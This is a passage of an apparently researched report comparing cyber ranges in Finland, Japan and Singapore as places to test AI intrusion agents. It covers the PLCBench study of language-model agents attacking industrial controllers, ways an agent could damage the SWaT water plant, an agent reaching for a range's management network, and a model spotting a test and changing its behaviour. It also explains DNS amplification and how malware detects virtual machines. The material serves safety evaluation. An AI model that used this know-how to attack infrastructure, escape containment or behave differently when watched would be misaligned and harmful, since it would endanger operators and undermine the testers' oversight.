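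Attackers can also use name servers to amplify traffic. They send small queries that appear to come from the victim, and the servers send much larger answers to the victim. Vatanen reports that this can multiply the traffic by a factor of up to 54. A flood of realistic size would be expensive for any range to absorb, so he recommends narrower links. At that maximum, an attacker could fill a victim's 10-megabit-per-second link with less than 0.2 megabits per second of queries. The attack would also require at least some of the range's networks to let senders forge their addresses.

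Websites also need certificates, which a browser accepts only if they trace back to an authority it already trusts. The range therefore needs its own certificate authority, and its operators have to install that authority's root certificate on every machine. Otherwise every copied site would trigger a warning, and trainees would learn to ignore warnings.

On top of these layers are the public services, most of which Vatanen justifies by the attacks or pressures they make possible:

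| Copied service | What it adds to an exercise |
|---|---|
| Social media | Channels for hidden commands, and for activists to threaten their targets |
| News sites | Public pressure on the defenders, and pages that attackers can infect |
| Advertising network | Malware that reaches visitors through a site the attacker has not broken into |
| Cloud storage and email | Data theft through services that employees use every day |
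| Forums, text-sharing sites and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations | Places for criminals to meet and publish what they have stolen |
| Update servers | Control over which security fixes are available |

Organisers control the update servers, so they can imitate a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that has no fix yet. They choose a flaw that is already public and withhold the fix, so nobody has to find or buy an undisclosed flaw. This works with people who accept the premise of the exercise, but an AI agent's training data may already include the flaw, as it may include the published weaknesses used at Crossed Swords.

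The last layer is traffic. Vatanen wants simulated people outside the target organisations to browse, send email, chat and post on social media. Simulated employees inside should log in, open shared files and cause the everyday faults that IT staff have to tell apart from attacks. The range should also generate the junk traffic that reaches any real network, including port scans, malformed packets and password guessing. Organisers should be able to make all this activity random or constant.

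Vatanen's thesis does not cover how much traffic of each kind would be realistic, which is also hard to determine in practice. According to a summary of a customer story by Ixia, a maker of network testing equipment, JYVSECTEC's own tools could not generate complex sessions with many users, so it bought Ixia's BreakingPoint traffic generator. The summary is undated marketing material, and JYVSECTEC may have changed tools since.

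### Keeping the real internet out

A range that contains working malware and uses real addresses has to be isolated. Vatanen cites a Finnish law against possessing malicious software in order to disrupt computer systems, and a government bill that excludes academic and scientific use from the ban. He recommends at least blocking internet traffic between the range and outside networks.

Full isolation, however, would make some tools useless. Many security products download lists of new threats from their manufacturer, and participants like to bring their own files. Vatanen therefore proposes two "airlocks", one giving security products access to selected real services and the other moving files into the range without a direct network connection, to prevent leaks. He suggests keeping security products at the same update level as the rest of the range, because they might otherwise recognise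 an attack that is supposed to be new. An AI agent built on a hosted model would also need an opening for the model's traffic.

People can still take part remotely. In January 2021 the pandemic forced Jamk to move an exercise online, and 36 people from 22 organisations investigated an intrusion on RGCE.

Jamk has also worked on connecting RGCE to other ranges. *Technical specification for federation of cyber ranges* (Piispanen, 2018) lists 17 requirements for a network linking ranges, plus a checklist of problems to solve once the connection works. Jamk demonstrated such a link during the 2021 exercise. An outside laboratory could in principle connect its own range to RGCE's internet instead of moving its systems to Jyväskylä, though each link would make isolation harder to guarantee.

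### Hospitals, ports and ministries

RGCE contains several dozen modelled organisations from sectors that matter to society, according to Jamk's *National cyber security exercise strengthened the competence of municipal and logistics operators* (2026). Staff adapt them for each exercise. In a healthcare exercise reported by Jamk (2025), the attackers' targets included patient records, hospital pharmacies and home care systems.

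Karjalainen and Kokkonen want these models to include industrial equipment as well as office computers, and to depend on each other. For example, if an attacker disables the range's electricity company, the hospital should be affected too. Organisers may imitate such a knock-on effect without attacking the second organisation.

RGCE's main users are the Finnish authorities, who practise in national exercises called KYHA. Jamk has run these since 2013 and held four a year by 2023, according to its *National cyber exercise targeted online services familiar to citizens* (2023). In September 2023, more than 200 people from nearly 20 organisations, including the police, the Defence Forces and the Border Guard, faced attacks from a fictional state by several routes. Jamk's *National cyber exercise tests the skills of security authorities* (2023) reports that staff modelled each participant's technology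 in RGCE, and that the organisations could handle the situation only by combining what they knew. High North News' *Finland Strengthens Cybersecurity in the North With Extensive Exercising* reports more than 1,800 first-time participants since 2021.

Participants rated the overall success of the exercises 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 4 in 2021–2024, but this rating is weak evidence of how closely RGCE resembles the real internet.

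Jamk held the latest exercise for security authorities on 21–25 September 2026. According to Jamk's *Cyber Security*, AI was a target for the first time. Jamk's summary describes no AI attackers.

### Who runs RGCE, and who can use it

RGCE belongs to the university sector, but the state relies on it. The research register names Jamk as the organisation responsible for it, and the programmes that implement Finland's cybersecurity strategy mention it as a provider of exercises. The Ministry of Transport and Communications cooperates with JYVSECTEC on the KYHA exercises, and the Security Committee, a government coordination body, has a guiding role. *JYVSECTEC* (2019), published by Business Finland, the state's trade promotion agency, calls RGCE the country's national cyber range. RGCE is national in the sense that it has government recognition and public funding, though the state does not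 own it directly.

The EU and private companies paid for JYVSECTEC's start in 2011. Since then Jamk has carried out development work worth nearly 25 million euros, according to Jamk's *Cyber attacks may call for government-level decision-making* (2025). The figure covers expertise as well as technology, so it is not the cost of building RGCE alone.

Recent funding has mostly gone to particular sectors. From August 2022 to June 2026, Jamk and the National Emergency Supply Agency, which prepares Finland for disruptions to essential goods and services, paid to extend RGCE to logistics, water supply and finance. More than 300 people took part in three pilot exercises, according to the agency's *Digital world enables continuous cyber security training for critical sectors* (2026). They are now funding an environment for manufacturers, centred on the systems that control production. *Valmistavan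 teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä* (2026), published under the agency's Finnish name, Huoltovarmuuskeskus, describes the project. It runs until the end of 2028 and could eventually offer industrial targets of the kind that KYPO lacks.

Outsiders can approach Jamk as customers or research partners. Telia, a mobile network operator, and Keskimaa, a retail cooperative, have held a joint exercise there. The research register lists research and development services on RGCE, with artificial intelligence and machine learning among the keywords. Until the end of 2028, the Ministry of Education and Culture is funding a Jamk project to develop its cybersecurity research internationally. Jamk is also a partner in CITADEL Range. A foreign laboratory therefore has better grounds for asking to use RGCE than a military range.

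Jamk's cybersecurity page lists tuition fees for its degrees but no price for time on RGCE, and it has no code to download. A laboratory would probably have to negotiate both the price and permission to run an attacking agent. It could also build its own small internet from Vatanen's list, which is free to read and explains what to build, but it would have to do most of the engineering itself.

### What the copy would add to a test of an AI intruder

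A tester could start an agent on RGCE's internet with only the name of a company. The agent would have to find the company's systems among many others, set up a server to receive connections, and choose between attacking the company directly and going through a supplier. A range with a single network tests only the later part of this work. Vatanen's requirements include ready-made botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that an attacker can command. The tester would have to decide whether to give the agent one, since the test would be easier if the agent didn't have to assemble its own.

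RGCE's simulated internet also includes organizations outside the agreed test. An AI agent might break into an internet provider to reach its target, or scan the addresses of an unrelated hospital. This would harm those organizations on the real internet, but on RGCE a tester could record it safely, provided the logs cover the whole simulated internet and not just the target company.

A tester could measure an agent's stealth by running it against the same company with the background traffic off and then on, and comparing how often and how quickly the defenders noticed it. Keeping the traffic constant would give each agent the same conditions, and randomizing it would show whether the result depended on one pattern. But the junk traffic could set off decoys like those at Crossed Swords, and the tester would have to filter it out.

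Gaps in realism may also matter more for a language model than for a trainee, who knows that the news site is a copy and plays along. A model trained on the real internet might detect from missing pages, scripted users or an unfamiliar root certificate that it is in a test, and change its behaviour.

Repeating a test would be harder on RGCE than on KYPO, where each trial has its own sandbox. If an agent diverts a provider's traffic or fills a forum with stolen data, the next agent starts in a changed environment. The tester would have to restore the shared internet after every trial or use much more hardware to give each agent a copy. Jamk doesn't give a reset time in its public descriptions of RGCE, so the number of trials it could run in a day is unknown.

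No published study appears to have tested an AI intrusion agent on RGCE or measured how much a copied internet changes an agent's success rate. It is also unclear how closely RGCE's traffic matches traffic on real networks. Jamk could check how well the traffic matches without an AI agent, since it can already capture traffic at several layers of the range and could compare it with recordings from a working organisation.

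## What do Japan's StarBED and CYDER provide, and to whom?

StarBED lends researchers whole computers, and CYDER trains people to respond to cyberattacks. Japan's state-run National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) operates both. NICT has used StarBED to host CYDER's exercise networks, but the two have different users and access rules.

### From 512 servers to about 250

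StarBED, in Nomi, Ishikawa Prefecture, began as an imitation of the internet, like Finland's RGCE. According to NICT's *History of StarBED Project*, one of the institute's predecessors opened it in April 2002 with 512 servers. Until then, research organisations that wanted to test network technology at scale had each built their own facility. NICT's *What's StarBED5* explains that a permanent shared facility was meant to cut costs and let researchers reuse each other's tools and know-how.

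NICT has since retired all the original machines. NICT's *StarBED Equipment* lists 1,398 servers in April 2014, but NICT offered only about 250 in the 2023 fiscal year (NICT 2024). The newer servers are far more powerful. NICT's *Our Center* describes servers installed in 2023 with 512 GB of memory each and, apparently, two 28-core processors. If all 250 match that description, they have about 128 TB of memory in total, roughly twice as much as the 1,398 servers had.

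NICT also advertises emulation on the scale of a million devices. Nagano (2026) repeats the figure in *NICT総合テストベッドの今後の方向性*, a presentation of the institute's plans for its testbeds. A million devices spread over 250 servers would mean 4,000 per server, with 128 MB of memory per device. That might be enough for a simple sensor but not for an office computer running Windows, so a realistic company network on StarBED would have to be much smaller.

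The fifth generation of the project, StarBED5, started in 2021 and aims to combine simulation, emulation and real equipment in one experiment. Miyachi's *無線エミュレーションを可能とするStarBED支援ソフトウェアのアーキテクチャの設計* describes a trial that imitated wireless traffic around a warehouse district in Yokohama. It used 100 virtual machines, apparently one for each of 45 pedestrians, 45 cars and 10 base stations. Software calculated in advance how the pedestrians and cars would move and how this would affect the radio links, and an emulator then applied the results to wired connections. Real attack tools should work on such machines, although the radio waves are only calculated.

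### How an experimenter builds a network

StarBED gives users physical servers with no fixed operating system and lets them connect their own hardware. Users choose which machines can reach each other, and the switches group the machines into virtual local area networks (VLANs), which separate traffic as if the machines were on different cables. Users can therefore change an experiment's network layout without moving any cables.

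StarBED's support software loads the machines. The original program, SpringOS, dates from around 2000. NICT's *StarBED3とは* lists its main functions as turning servers on and off remotely, copying a disk image from one machine to others, and running commands on many machines at once. To build a network of a hundred identical computers, a user could set up one, copy its disk to the other 99, assign the VLANs and start every machine's software together.

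Miyachi notes that SpringOS predates cloud computing and comes from a time when there were few tools for automatic configuration. He describes plans for a replacement with better logging, simpler control of experiments and an online portal for applications. This may be TENTOU, a program listed in the institute's 2024 brochure that manages the testbed and installs users' software. According to NICT's *What's New*, the current software can install disk images, configure switches and run commands on each machine.

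Administrative traffic travels over a separate management network, so it does not disturb the experiment. Experimenters can also collect logs over this network, which would help in testing an AI intrusion agent because the logging would leave few traces on the network under attack. But an agent that took full control of a server might find the server's connection to the management network and try to use it, so the tester would have to block or at least monitor that connection.

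StarBED provides computers and connections, and users set up their own targets. A laboratory could install the Czech KYPO platform there to build and reset its scenarios, but disk space would be tight. The Belgian server that held 30 small KYPO sandboxes had 1.7 TB of disk. A current StarBED server has two 480 GB drives that hold identical copies of the data, so it would have room for at most 11 sandboxes of 41 GB each.

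### Why use bare machines?

NICT allows malware tests on StarBED, which it keeps isolated from the internet. Some malware checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, because security analysts often use virtual machines to study it. It may query the processor for signs of a hypervisor, look for device names that virtualisation software creates, or time instructions that run more slowly under a hypervisor. If it detects one, it may do nothing, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A bare machine has no hypervisor to detect.

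An AI agent could make the same checks but would learn less from them. Many companies run their real servers on virtual machines, so finding one is weak evidence of a test. Using physical machines also doesn't remove other clues, such as employees who never write an email.

Bare machines suit performance tests too, because the hardware's capacity is known and no other user's virtual machines compete for it. Researchers can also use them to study attacks on firmware, the software built into a computer's components, which a virtual machine only imitates.

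StarBED's physical servers take longer to reset than virtual machines, which an operator can usually return to a saved state quickly. A physical server needs its disk rewritten. The drives in StarBED's servers connect at 6 gigabits per second, so rewriting all 480 GB would take at least 11 minutes, though a smaller image would take less. Firmware changes could survive the rewrite, and the next test would then start on a machine that a previous agent had altered.

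### Who may reserve StarBED?

NICT's *Utilization Procedure* opens StarBED to any research institution or researcher in industry, academia or government who signs a research contract with the institute. Under rules dated October 2024, NICT has offered StarBED to outsiders only for joint research, though they can use some of its other laboratories without a joint project. Companies can test products on StarBED but would not qualify if they only wanted to rent servers for their ordinary business.

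Applicants submit a research plan and a draft contract. According to NICT's user guide, approval usually takes about a month, or about three if several institutions are involved or the project handles personal data. Users then request servers for a two-month period, normally by the 15th of the month before it starts, and may not get as many as they asked for. They must reapply every fiscal year.

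NICT can waive the fee for joint research. Holders of its research contracts and grants can use StarBED free, according to NICT's guide for those groups, *委託研究または助成事業におけるBeyond 5G共用研究開発テストベッド利用についてのご案内* (2026). Users can do most work remotely through an encrypted connection.

StarBED's terms contain little that would stop a laboratory from publishing results. Users must credit StarBED, send the institute a copy of what they publish and give notice before a press release. They are responsible for whatever they build on the testbed and must pay for any damage they cause deliberately or through negligence. Staff give support only on weekdays from 10:00 to 17:00, so a laboratory that ran an agent overnight would have to supervise it without their help.

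The rules for foreign users are less clear. NICT's *Before Using StarBED*, a notice from the project's third generation (2011–2016), said that overseas users could not sign a joint research contract directly with the institute and had to work with a Japanese partner who had one. The current English page does not repeat this restriction or say that it has been lifted, and it refers applicants to instructions in Japanese. A foreign laboratory should therefore expect to need a Japanese university or company as a partner unless NICT confirms otherwise.

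Foreign users have also lost a convenient connection through JGN, NICT's research network, which had access points in Singapore, Bangkok and Seattle. NICT scheduled JGN's international lines to close in December 2025. The encrypted connection over the ordinary internet would be enough to control an experiment but could not move very large recordings quickly.

As on RGCE, an AI agent built on a hosted model would need an exception to StarBED's network isolation, which the laboratory would have to arrange with NICT. An open-weight model could run inside StarBED, but the published specification lists no graphics processors, which large models normally need to run at a useful speed. The laboratory could bring its own, since StarBED accepts users' hardware.

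StarBED's long-term future is also uncertain. The government has asked NICT to review and concentrate its testbeds with cost in mind, and NICT plans a successor called the B5G Innovation Testbed. StarBED was still available in May 2026. Nagano counts 208 projects and 105 institutions across all of NICT's testbeds from 2021 to 2025 but gives no separate figure for StarBED.

### A CYDER exercise

NICT has run CYDER (Cyber Defense Exercise with Recurrence) through its National Cyber Training Center since 2017, and NICT News (2025) lists the institute's cyber training among its public services. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」*, the exercise is for IT staff in national agencies, certain public corporations, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

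The centre trains about 3,000 security operators a year, according to Hanada (2024), who works there. Most of them presumably attend CYDER. The centre also teaches about 40 young developers a year to create security tools in a separate programme.

CYDER trainees work in teams of up to four. Each team gets its own sandboxed copy of an office network, with web, mail and file servers, firewalls and staff computers. The team has to notice that a simulated attack has taken place, decide what is most urgent, investigate the machines, limit the damage and restore the service. The exercise assumes that the organisation can call in an outside security company, as a small town hall would probably have to. The team also writes a report for the people affected and discusses how to prevent another incident.

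The 2026 programme from NICT (2026) has four levels:

| Course | Level | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-CYDER | Newcomers to security | Online videos, at any time during the course period |
| A | Beginner, with close support | One day in a group |
| B | Intermediate, based on solving problems | One day in a group |
| C | Upper intermediate, close to real conditions | Two days in a group |

Participants in the group courses first study online for two to five hours. In 2026 the centre was testing an online version of the B course, with half a day of group work followed by individual practice on virtual machines. NICT reserved places on 18 November for people from areas where the B course does not run in person (NICT, 2026). The centre had already taken the A course to all 47 prefectures in the 2017 fiscal year.

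CYDER would be a poor test of an attacking agent, because its attacks are scripted. It could be a better test of an AI defender, since teams have to find evidence on real machines and explain it. But much of the work involves judgement and talking to people, and instructors would have to mark the results.

### How NICT produces its scenarios

NICT bases CYDER's scenarios on real incidents. At first, staff wrote each scenario and built its network by hand. In 2018 the centre introduced CYDERANGE, which generates both automatically and adapts them to the trainees' profile. In its press release, *サイバー演習自動化システム“CYDERANGE”の開発と実運用の開始*, NICT promised large savings and said the system would support more than 100 exercises a year. At 3,000 trainees a year, that would be about 30 people, or seven or eight teams, per exercise.

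The same kind of automation would help anyone testing AI agents, because a model cannot have memorised a scenario created after it was trained. However, the press release gives no measurements of how varied the generated scenarios are. If CYDERANGE mostly changes names and addresses, an agent could still recognise the underlying incident.

According to NICT's annual report for fiscal year 2017, the centre built CYDER's virtual networks on StarBED and trained about twice as many people as in the previous year. NICT has since replaced StarBED's servers, and it is unclear how much of today's CYDER still runs on StarBED.

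Other security exercises still use StarBED. It hosted the Hardening contests, in which teams defend an online shop, 18 times from 2012 to the end of 2025. It also regularly provides practice networks for enPiT-Pro, a security education programme.

For the Tokyo Olympics, the centre ran a more aggressive exercise, Cyber Colosseo, in which trainees both attacked and defended. According to the same annual report, such exercises were rare in Japan because they needed up-to-date attack data and were hard and expensive to set up. The centre used StarBED and its own security research to overcome both problems. Of the institute's exercises, Cyber Colosseo is the most similar to Crossed Swords, though its purpose was to improve defence.

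The centre reused its experience for the 2025 World Expo. *"CIDLE" Cyber Incident Defense Learning for Expo 2025 Osaka, Kansai, Japan* (Abe and Hanada, 2025) describes a training programme for more than 600 people between 2023 and early 2025. Beginners worked through a ransomware attack on a hospital, while advanced trainees analysed malware and logs with standard tools such as Wireshark, which displays network traffic. Over 90% of those who answered a survey about the group courses felt that their knowledge or skills had improved, though, as at Crossed Swords, the survey recorded opinions rather than measured skills.

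Organisations that want more than a place on a course have fewer documented options. NICT News mentions a platform for sharing security information and training experts across industry, universities and government. NICT also permits training on StarBED, so a university with a research contract could run its own exercise there, as enPiT-Pro does, but it would have to bring its own scenarios.

### CyTrONE and how it compares with KYPO

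A laboratory that needs ready-made training software could use CyTrONE, an open-source platform from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), also in Nomi. Its two main parts are CyRIS, which builds the cyber range from a description file, and CyLMS, which puts the questions and lessons into the teaching website Moodle. *サイバーセキュリティ演習フレームワークCyTrONE コンテンツ作成* (Beuran, 2022) shows trainees connecting to the range by command line or remote desktop. An AI agent could use the command line and ignore Moodle.

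In *Capability Assessment Methodology and Comparative Analysis of Cybersecurity Training Platforms*, Beuran, Vykopal and colleagues (2023) drew up 58 criteria and used them to compare CyTrONE with KYPO. The criteria fall into three groups, covering how a platform describes its content, manages the network environment and supports training. The first group has 13 criteria for defining the sandbox and 12 for the tasks. For each criterion, an assessor chooses the description that best fits the platform, from level 0 (the function is missing) through level 1 (the minimum) to level 3 (the maximum).

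Several of the sandbox criteria would matter in an AI test:

- which kinds of machines and operating systems the platform can run;
- whether it can include physical devices, such as industrial controllers;
- what limits it places on the layout of the network;
- how it isolates the sandboxes.

Other criteria concern convenience, such as whether a platform has documentation or a tool to check scenario files for errors. A laboratory choosing software for an AI test should look at the criteria one by one, because a platform could do well overall by being pleasant to teach with and still have weak isolation. Some criteria also have fewer than three levels, so a one-level gap does not always mean the same thing.

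The assessors had built the two platforms, so they knew details that an outsider would miss, but they were also assessing their own work. They were interested in training and deliberately left out security testing, so the comparison does not cover how quickly a platform can repeat a trial or how well it records an attacker's actions. The comparison also dates from January 2023, before Masaryk University replaced KYPO with CyberRangeCZ, so anyone choosing between the two platforms today would have to repeat it.

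### Plans for AI

NICT's AI work covers much more than security, and its testbeds already offer a multilingual speech translation service. In 2025, NICT News described research into protecting AI systems and using AI in security work only in general terms. Nagano's plan for the new testbed calls for functions to evaluate technologies that use AI, including large language models. Its examples include network control, communication between AI systems, and disaster simulation, but not intrusion or automated defence.

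The plan would still give a laboratory a better argument for joint research. The new testbed is also meant to reproduce large networks repeatably, which an AI intrusion test needs. But the laboratory would have to persuade NICT that an attacking agent belongs on a testbed whose main purpose is to bring new communications technology into use.

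## What has Singapore built, and who may use it?

Singapore has no single national range. The state has spread the work over several universities and the armed forces, whereas one Japanese institute runs both StarBED and CYDER. The National University of Singapore (NUS) hosts a general-purpose testbed, the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has small working water and power plants, and the military has its own range. Each facility has separate access rules. All prices below are in Singapore dollars.

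### An office that coordinates the facilities

The CyberSG R&D Programme Office, at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), is the main link between the civilian facilities. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore announced S$62 million for it over four years (CSA, 2023). The office started work in August 2023, so the money should last until about August 2027. Its main purpose is to turn research prototypes into products that security agencies and companies can use. It awards grants, tracks the country's researchers and is setting up a laboratory where universities, firms and members of the public can develop ideas with open data and software.

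CSA also gave the office the job of coordinating research at four existing facilities or groups:

- the National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (NCL) at NUS;
- iTrust, the SUTD centre that runs the water and power plants;
- the National Integrated Centre for Evaluation, a S$19.5 million facility at NTU for testing and certifying the security of products;
- the National Satellites of Excellence, which are university research programmes on themes such as trustworthy software.

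An outside laboratory would still have to approach NUS or SUTD directly, because the functions CSA lists do not include booking machines. The office's grants could, however, help a Singaporean partner pay for a joint project.

### The shared laboratory at NUS

NUS launched NCL on 21 February 2017 with S$8.4 million from the National Research Foundation, a government funding body. *New S$8.4m cyber security lab in NUS to boost capabilities* (Siew, 2017) reported that the laboratory could simulate more than 1,000 computers in a large attack and that NUS hoped to triple its capacity within the year. Researchers were already using it for about 20 projects, on topics such as cloud data and urban transport. *New S$8.4m national cybersecurity lab launched at NUS* (Lee, 2017) added that it held a large collection of malware for research and teaching.

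The laboratory still operates under the same name. It supported a national exercise in November 2025, and an April job notice, NUS's *Software Engineer, National Cybersecurity Research & Development Lab* (2026), offers a renewable two-year contract. The notice describes a cluster of more than 300 servers or other nodes. This is compatible with the 2017 figure, since each server can run several virtual machines. However, the number has not changed since at least 2023, and it is unclear whether NUS ever achieved the tripling.

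NCL (2024) lists its main services as virtual and bare machines, graphics processors, competitions and exercises, and ready-made security environments. Some of these environments replay the attacks of advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for a long time.

NCL's graphics processors would let a tester run an open-weight model next to the targets, whereas StarBED's published specification lists no such processors. NCL's staff also work with Ansible, Terraform and OpenStack, the same family of tools that KYPO uses, so a laboratory could probably move a scenario between the two platforms with moderate effort. The replayed attacks would be more useful for testing a defender than an attacker.

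NCL offers its services to universities, government bodies and industry, and takes enquiries by email. NUS did not give a price at the launch, and NCL's later announcements include neither a price nor information on whether a foreign group can open an account by itself. NCL (2023) reports visits by managers from China Unicom, a Chinese telecoms company, and by a Thai academic who came to explore the testbed. These visits show interest from abroad but don't establish that the visitors ran anything. Liang Zhenkai, one of the NUS professors who lead the laboratory, organised the Thai visit, so a foreign university's best approach is probably through a colleague at NUS.

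### A power grid that users could upload

In 2023 NCL was also due to get an on-demand range that imitates an electricity grid. Researchers at Illinois at Singapore, a research centre linked to the University of Illinois, designed it with a grant from NCL. In *ADSC creates platform for cybersecurity research* (Smith, 2023), the project's leader, Daisuke Mashima, says that attacking a real grid is almost impossible because the public depends on it, and that testbeds made of real equipment are expensive and hard to access.

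The range depends on SG-ML, a modelling language for describing smart grids. A user would write or adapt a description and upload it, and software would build the range on NCL's machines. The user could then attack or defend the grid without knowing much about power engineering. The team also planned a honeypot, or decoy, for real attackers and wanted to turn recordings of their attacks into a tool that repeats their methods.

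For an AI test, this design shares the main advantage of a KYPO sandbox, which is that a tester can delete a wrecked grid and build another. But it may never have become a standard service. Smith described plans, and NCL's 2024 list of services does not mention a smart grid. A laboratory interested in it should ask NCL whether the range works and whether outsiders can get the SG-ML files.

### Real pumps and real membranes

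The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) and the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) founded iTrust in 2012. Its first testbed, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), opened in March 2015 with funding from the ministry and guidance from PUB, the national water agency. It is a small treatment plant with real tanks, membranes and ultraviolet lamps, and it processes about 19 litres of water a minute. Cyber ranges usually simulate the industrial process in software instead.

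iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes a process in six stages:

1. Raw water enters a storage tank.
2. The plant disinfects the water and adjusts its acidity.
3. Ultrafiltration membranes remove particles larger than 0.1 micrometres.
4. Ultraviolet lamps remove free chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis membranes split the water into a purified stream and a rejected one.
6. Separate tanks hold the two streams, and the plant uses the rejected water to clean the ultrafiltration membranes.

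Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment, run the process. Operators watch it from a supervisory workstation that can override the controllers, and another machine records the data. Researchers can also load their own code into the controllers.

iTrust has since added a water distribution network (WaDi), an electric power testbed (EPIC), a testbed for internet-connected devices and MariOT, which reproduces a ship's onboard control systems. iTrust (2025) counts MariOT as its fourth testbed for critical infrastructure. The Singapore Maritime Institute paid S$4.77 million for it.

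Access is unusually open for facilities backed by a defence ministry. According to iTrust's *A one-of-a-kind garden of testbeds*, universities, companies and government agencies can use them for research, teaching, product tests and exercises. "All researchers, government organisations and industry" can also use three of the testbeds remotely, according to iTrust's *Remote access*. The rates below, from iTrust's *Rental costs of the testbeds and training platforms*, have applied to on-site use since July 2025.

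| Testbed | What it reproduces | Remote access | Private company | Research institute or government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment | Yes | S$445 | S$377 |
| WaDi | Water distribution | Yes | S$349 | S$296 |
| EPIC | Electric power | Yes | S$568 | S$481 |
| IoT | Internet-connected devices | Not listed | S$208 | S$176 |
| MariOT | Shipboard systems | Not listed | S$892 | S$754 |

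iTrust's collaborators in industry pay slightly less than other companies, and SUTD's own users pay least. Remote users pay a surcharge of 20%, and Singapore's 9% sales tax comes on top. The price list does not state whether the rates are per hour or per day, which makes a large difference to the cost of a long test.

SUTD has also built Cyber5G, a copy of a mobile phone network from the core to the radio equipment, and launched it with the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS) in November 2025. MINDEF's *Factsheet on Cyber5G Testbed* (2025) names Nokia among the builders and lists researchers, government agencies and industry as users. The testbed uses the same grade of equipment as phone companies, so participants see real delays and handovers between base stations. SUTD's *Cyber5G Testbed* gives no prices or booking procedure, and the testbed is missing from iTrust's price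 list, so anyone who wants to use it would have to ask SUTD.

### An AI agent on the water plant

A European university that wanted to test whether an AI agent can disrupt SWaT would send a booking request at least two weeks ahead and accept iTrust's terms and conditions. iTrust would then set up credentials and an encrypted connection to the plant's operational network, through which the university could reach the controllers and the operators' screens. The connection is available during office hours in Singapore, which fall mostly at night in Europe.

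A hosted model would be easier to use here than at most ranges, because the agent could run on the university's own computer, with one connection to the model's developer and another to the plant. This would put a machine controlled by an AI agent between the internet and a set of industrial controllers, so the university would have to block every other route through that machine. iTrust would also need to know that an AI agent is issuing the commands. Its public descriptions of remote access don't mention AI agents, so the university should get written permission rather than rely on the general invitation.

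The agent would also start near the end of a normal break-in, because real intruders usually have to get through an office network before they can reach a controller. To test the whole route, the university would have to put an office network in front of the plant. iTrust has done something similar with a "sister" centre, apparently NCL. It says the two connected their industrial and office platforms for a national exercise.

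Damage is a harder problem. The lamps in the fourth stage of SWaT remove free chlorine, which would otherwise oxidise the reverse osmosis membranes. If an agent switched off the lamps and kept the water flowing, it could ruin the membranes while the plant still appeared to work. It might also overfill a tank or run a pump without water. iTrust would then have to repair the plant. Less obvious wear could also spoil the measurements, since the next agent would attack a plant that behaves slightly differently.

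The testbeds are also connected to each other, and SWaT can send its purified water to WaDi, so an agent told to attack one plant might affect another. If the university let the agent load its own code into the controllers, as researchers are allowed to do, engineers would have to restore the original programs after each run and check them.

People have deliberately attacked SWaT for years without destroying it. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues recorded the plant in normal operation and under attack. But they could choose attacks in advance and judge what the equipment could withstand, whereas an AI agent chooses its actions during the test.

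Recent results suggest the risk is real. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial controllers to four simulated industrial processes and let agents built on five language models attack them. The agents had a network connection to the controller, as a remote user of SWaT would, and a description of the process and the harm they were to cause. They were not told which protocol the controller used or which of its variables affected the process.

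The researchers ran 240 trials, three for each combination of model, controller and process. In 75 of them (31.3%), the agent caused the specified harm and sustained it long enough to count. In 98 of the failed trials, the agent never managed to read valid data from the controller, and in 62 it changed a relevant variable but could not sustain the full effect. In the other five, it read data but never changed a relevant variable, so an agent that could read data usually went on to do so.

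Among agents that had changed a relevant variable, 44.2% reached the goal with limited feedback about the process and 64.0% with more. SWaT's operator screens could give an agent that extra feedback, so a university might withhold them at first to reduce the danger. These success rates would not carry over to SWaT, because the simulated processes were simplified and the researchers had chosen the goals.

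*PLCBench* is also a model for safer testing. The controllers were real, but the water, pumps and other machinery were simulated, so an agent could wreck the process without breaking expensive equipment. The researchers could reset the controllers and the simulation and check the result before the next trial. They scored the agent using network recordings, controller data and the simulated process, and ignored its own claims. However, a simulation can show only the damage its programmers included, and a simplified one would probably leave out gradual wear, such as chlorine damage to a membrane.

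A sensible university would first test its agents on real controllers with a simulated process, then take to Singapore only those that behave predictably. At the plant, it could use a filter on the encrypted connection to block dangerous commands, such as switching off the lamps. Written instructions to the agent would protect the plant less well. An iTrust engineer should also be able to stop the plant by hand, and both sides should agree beforehand on who pays for repairs.

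These precautions would make the test slow. The *PLCBench* trials averaged about half an hour. If restoring SWaT took another half hour, the university could run eight trials in an eight-hour day, compared with perhaps 480 longer trials on a single KYPO server. Restoring could easily take longer, since refilling a tank at the plant's normal rate takes more than five minutes per 100 litres.

Forty-eight trials, the number for each agent in the KYPO example, would then take six days. The research rate for SWaT is about S$493 with the remote surcharge and sales tax. Six days would cost about S$2,960 if that rate is daily and S$23,700 if it is hourly, excluding any repairs. A funded project could afford either amount, but that would cover only one agent.

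For some questions, researchers anywhere in the world can instead use free recordings from iTrust's testbeds, which iTrust usually provides within three working days of a request. The recordings could help to train or test a system that detects attacks, but like the Locked Shields recordings, they cannot respond to an attacker. A language model may already know the plant's layout from its training data, as it may know the published weaknesses used at Crossed Swords.

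### The military's range and the national exercise

The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) have had their own range, the Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC), since 2015. It is now the first part of a larger SAF Digital Range. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) scheduled the first phase for 2026, with an upgraded CyTEC that can use AI to help build larger and more realistic scenarios. The centre is now called the Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre.

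The range is for military training and for exercises with other agencies, owners of critical infrastructure and companies. MINDEF has not published a way for foreign universities to book it. MINDEF plans to connect overseas partners remotely for multinational exercises, so a foreign armed force might gain access that way. Singapore was also due to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise in July 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026).

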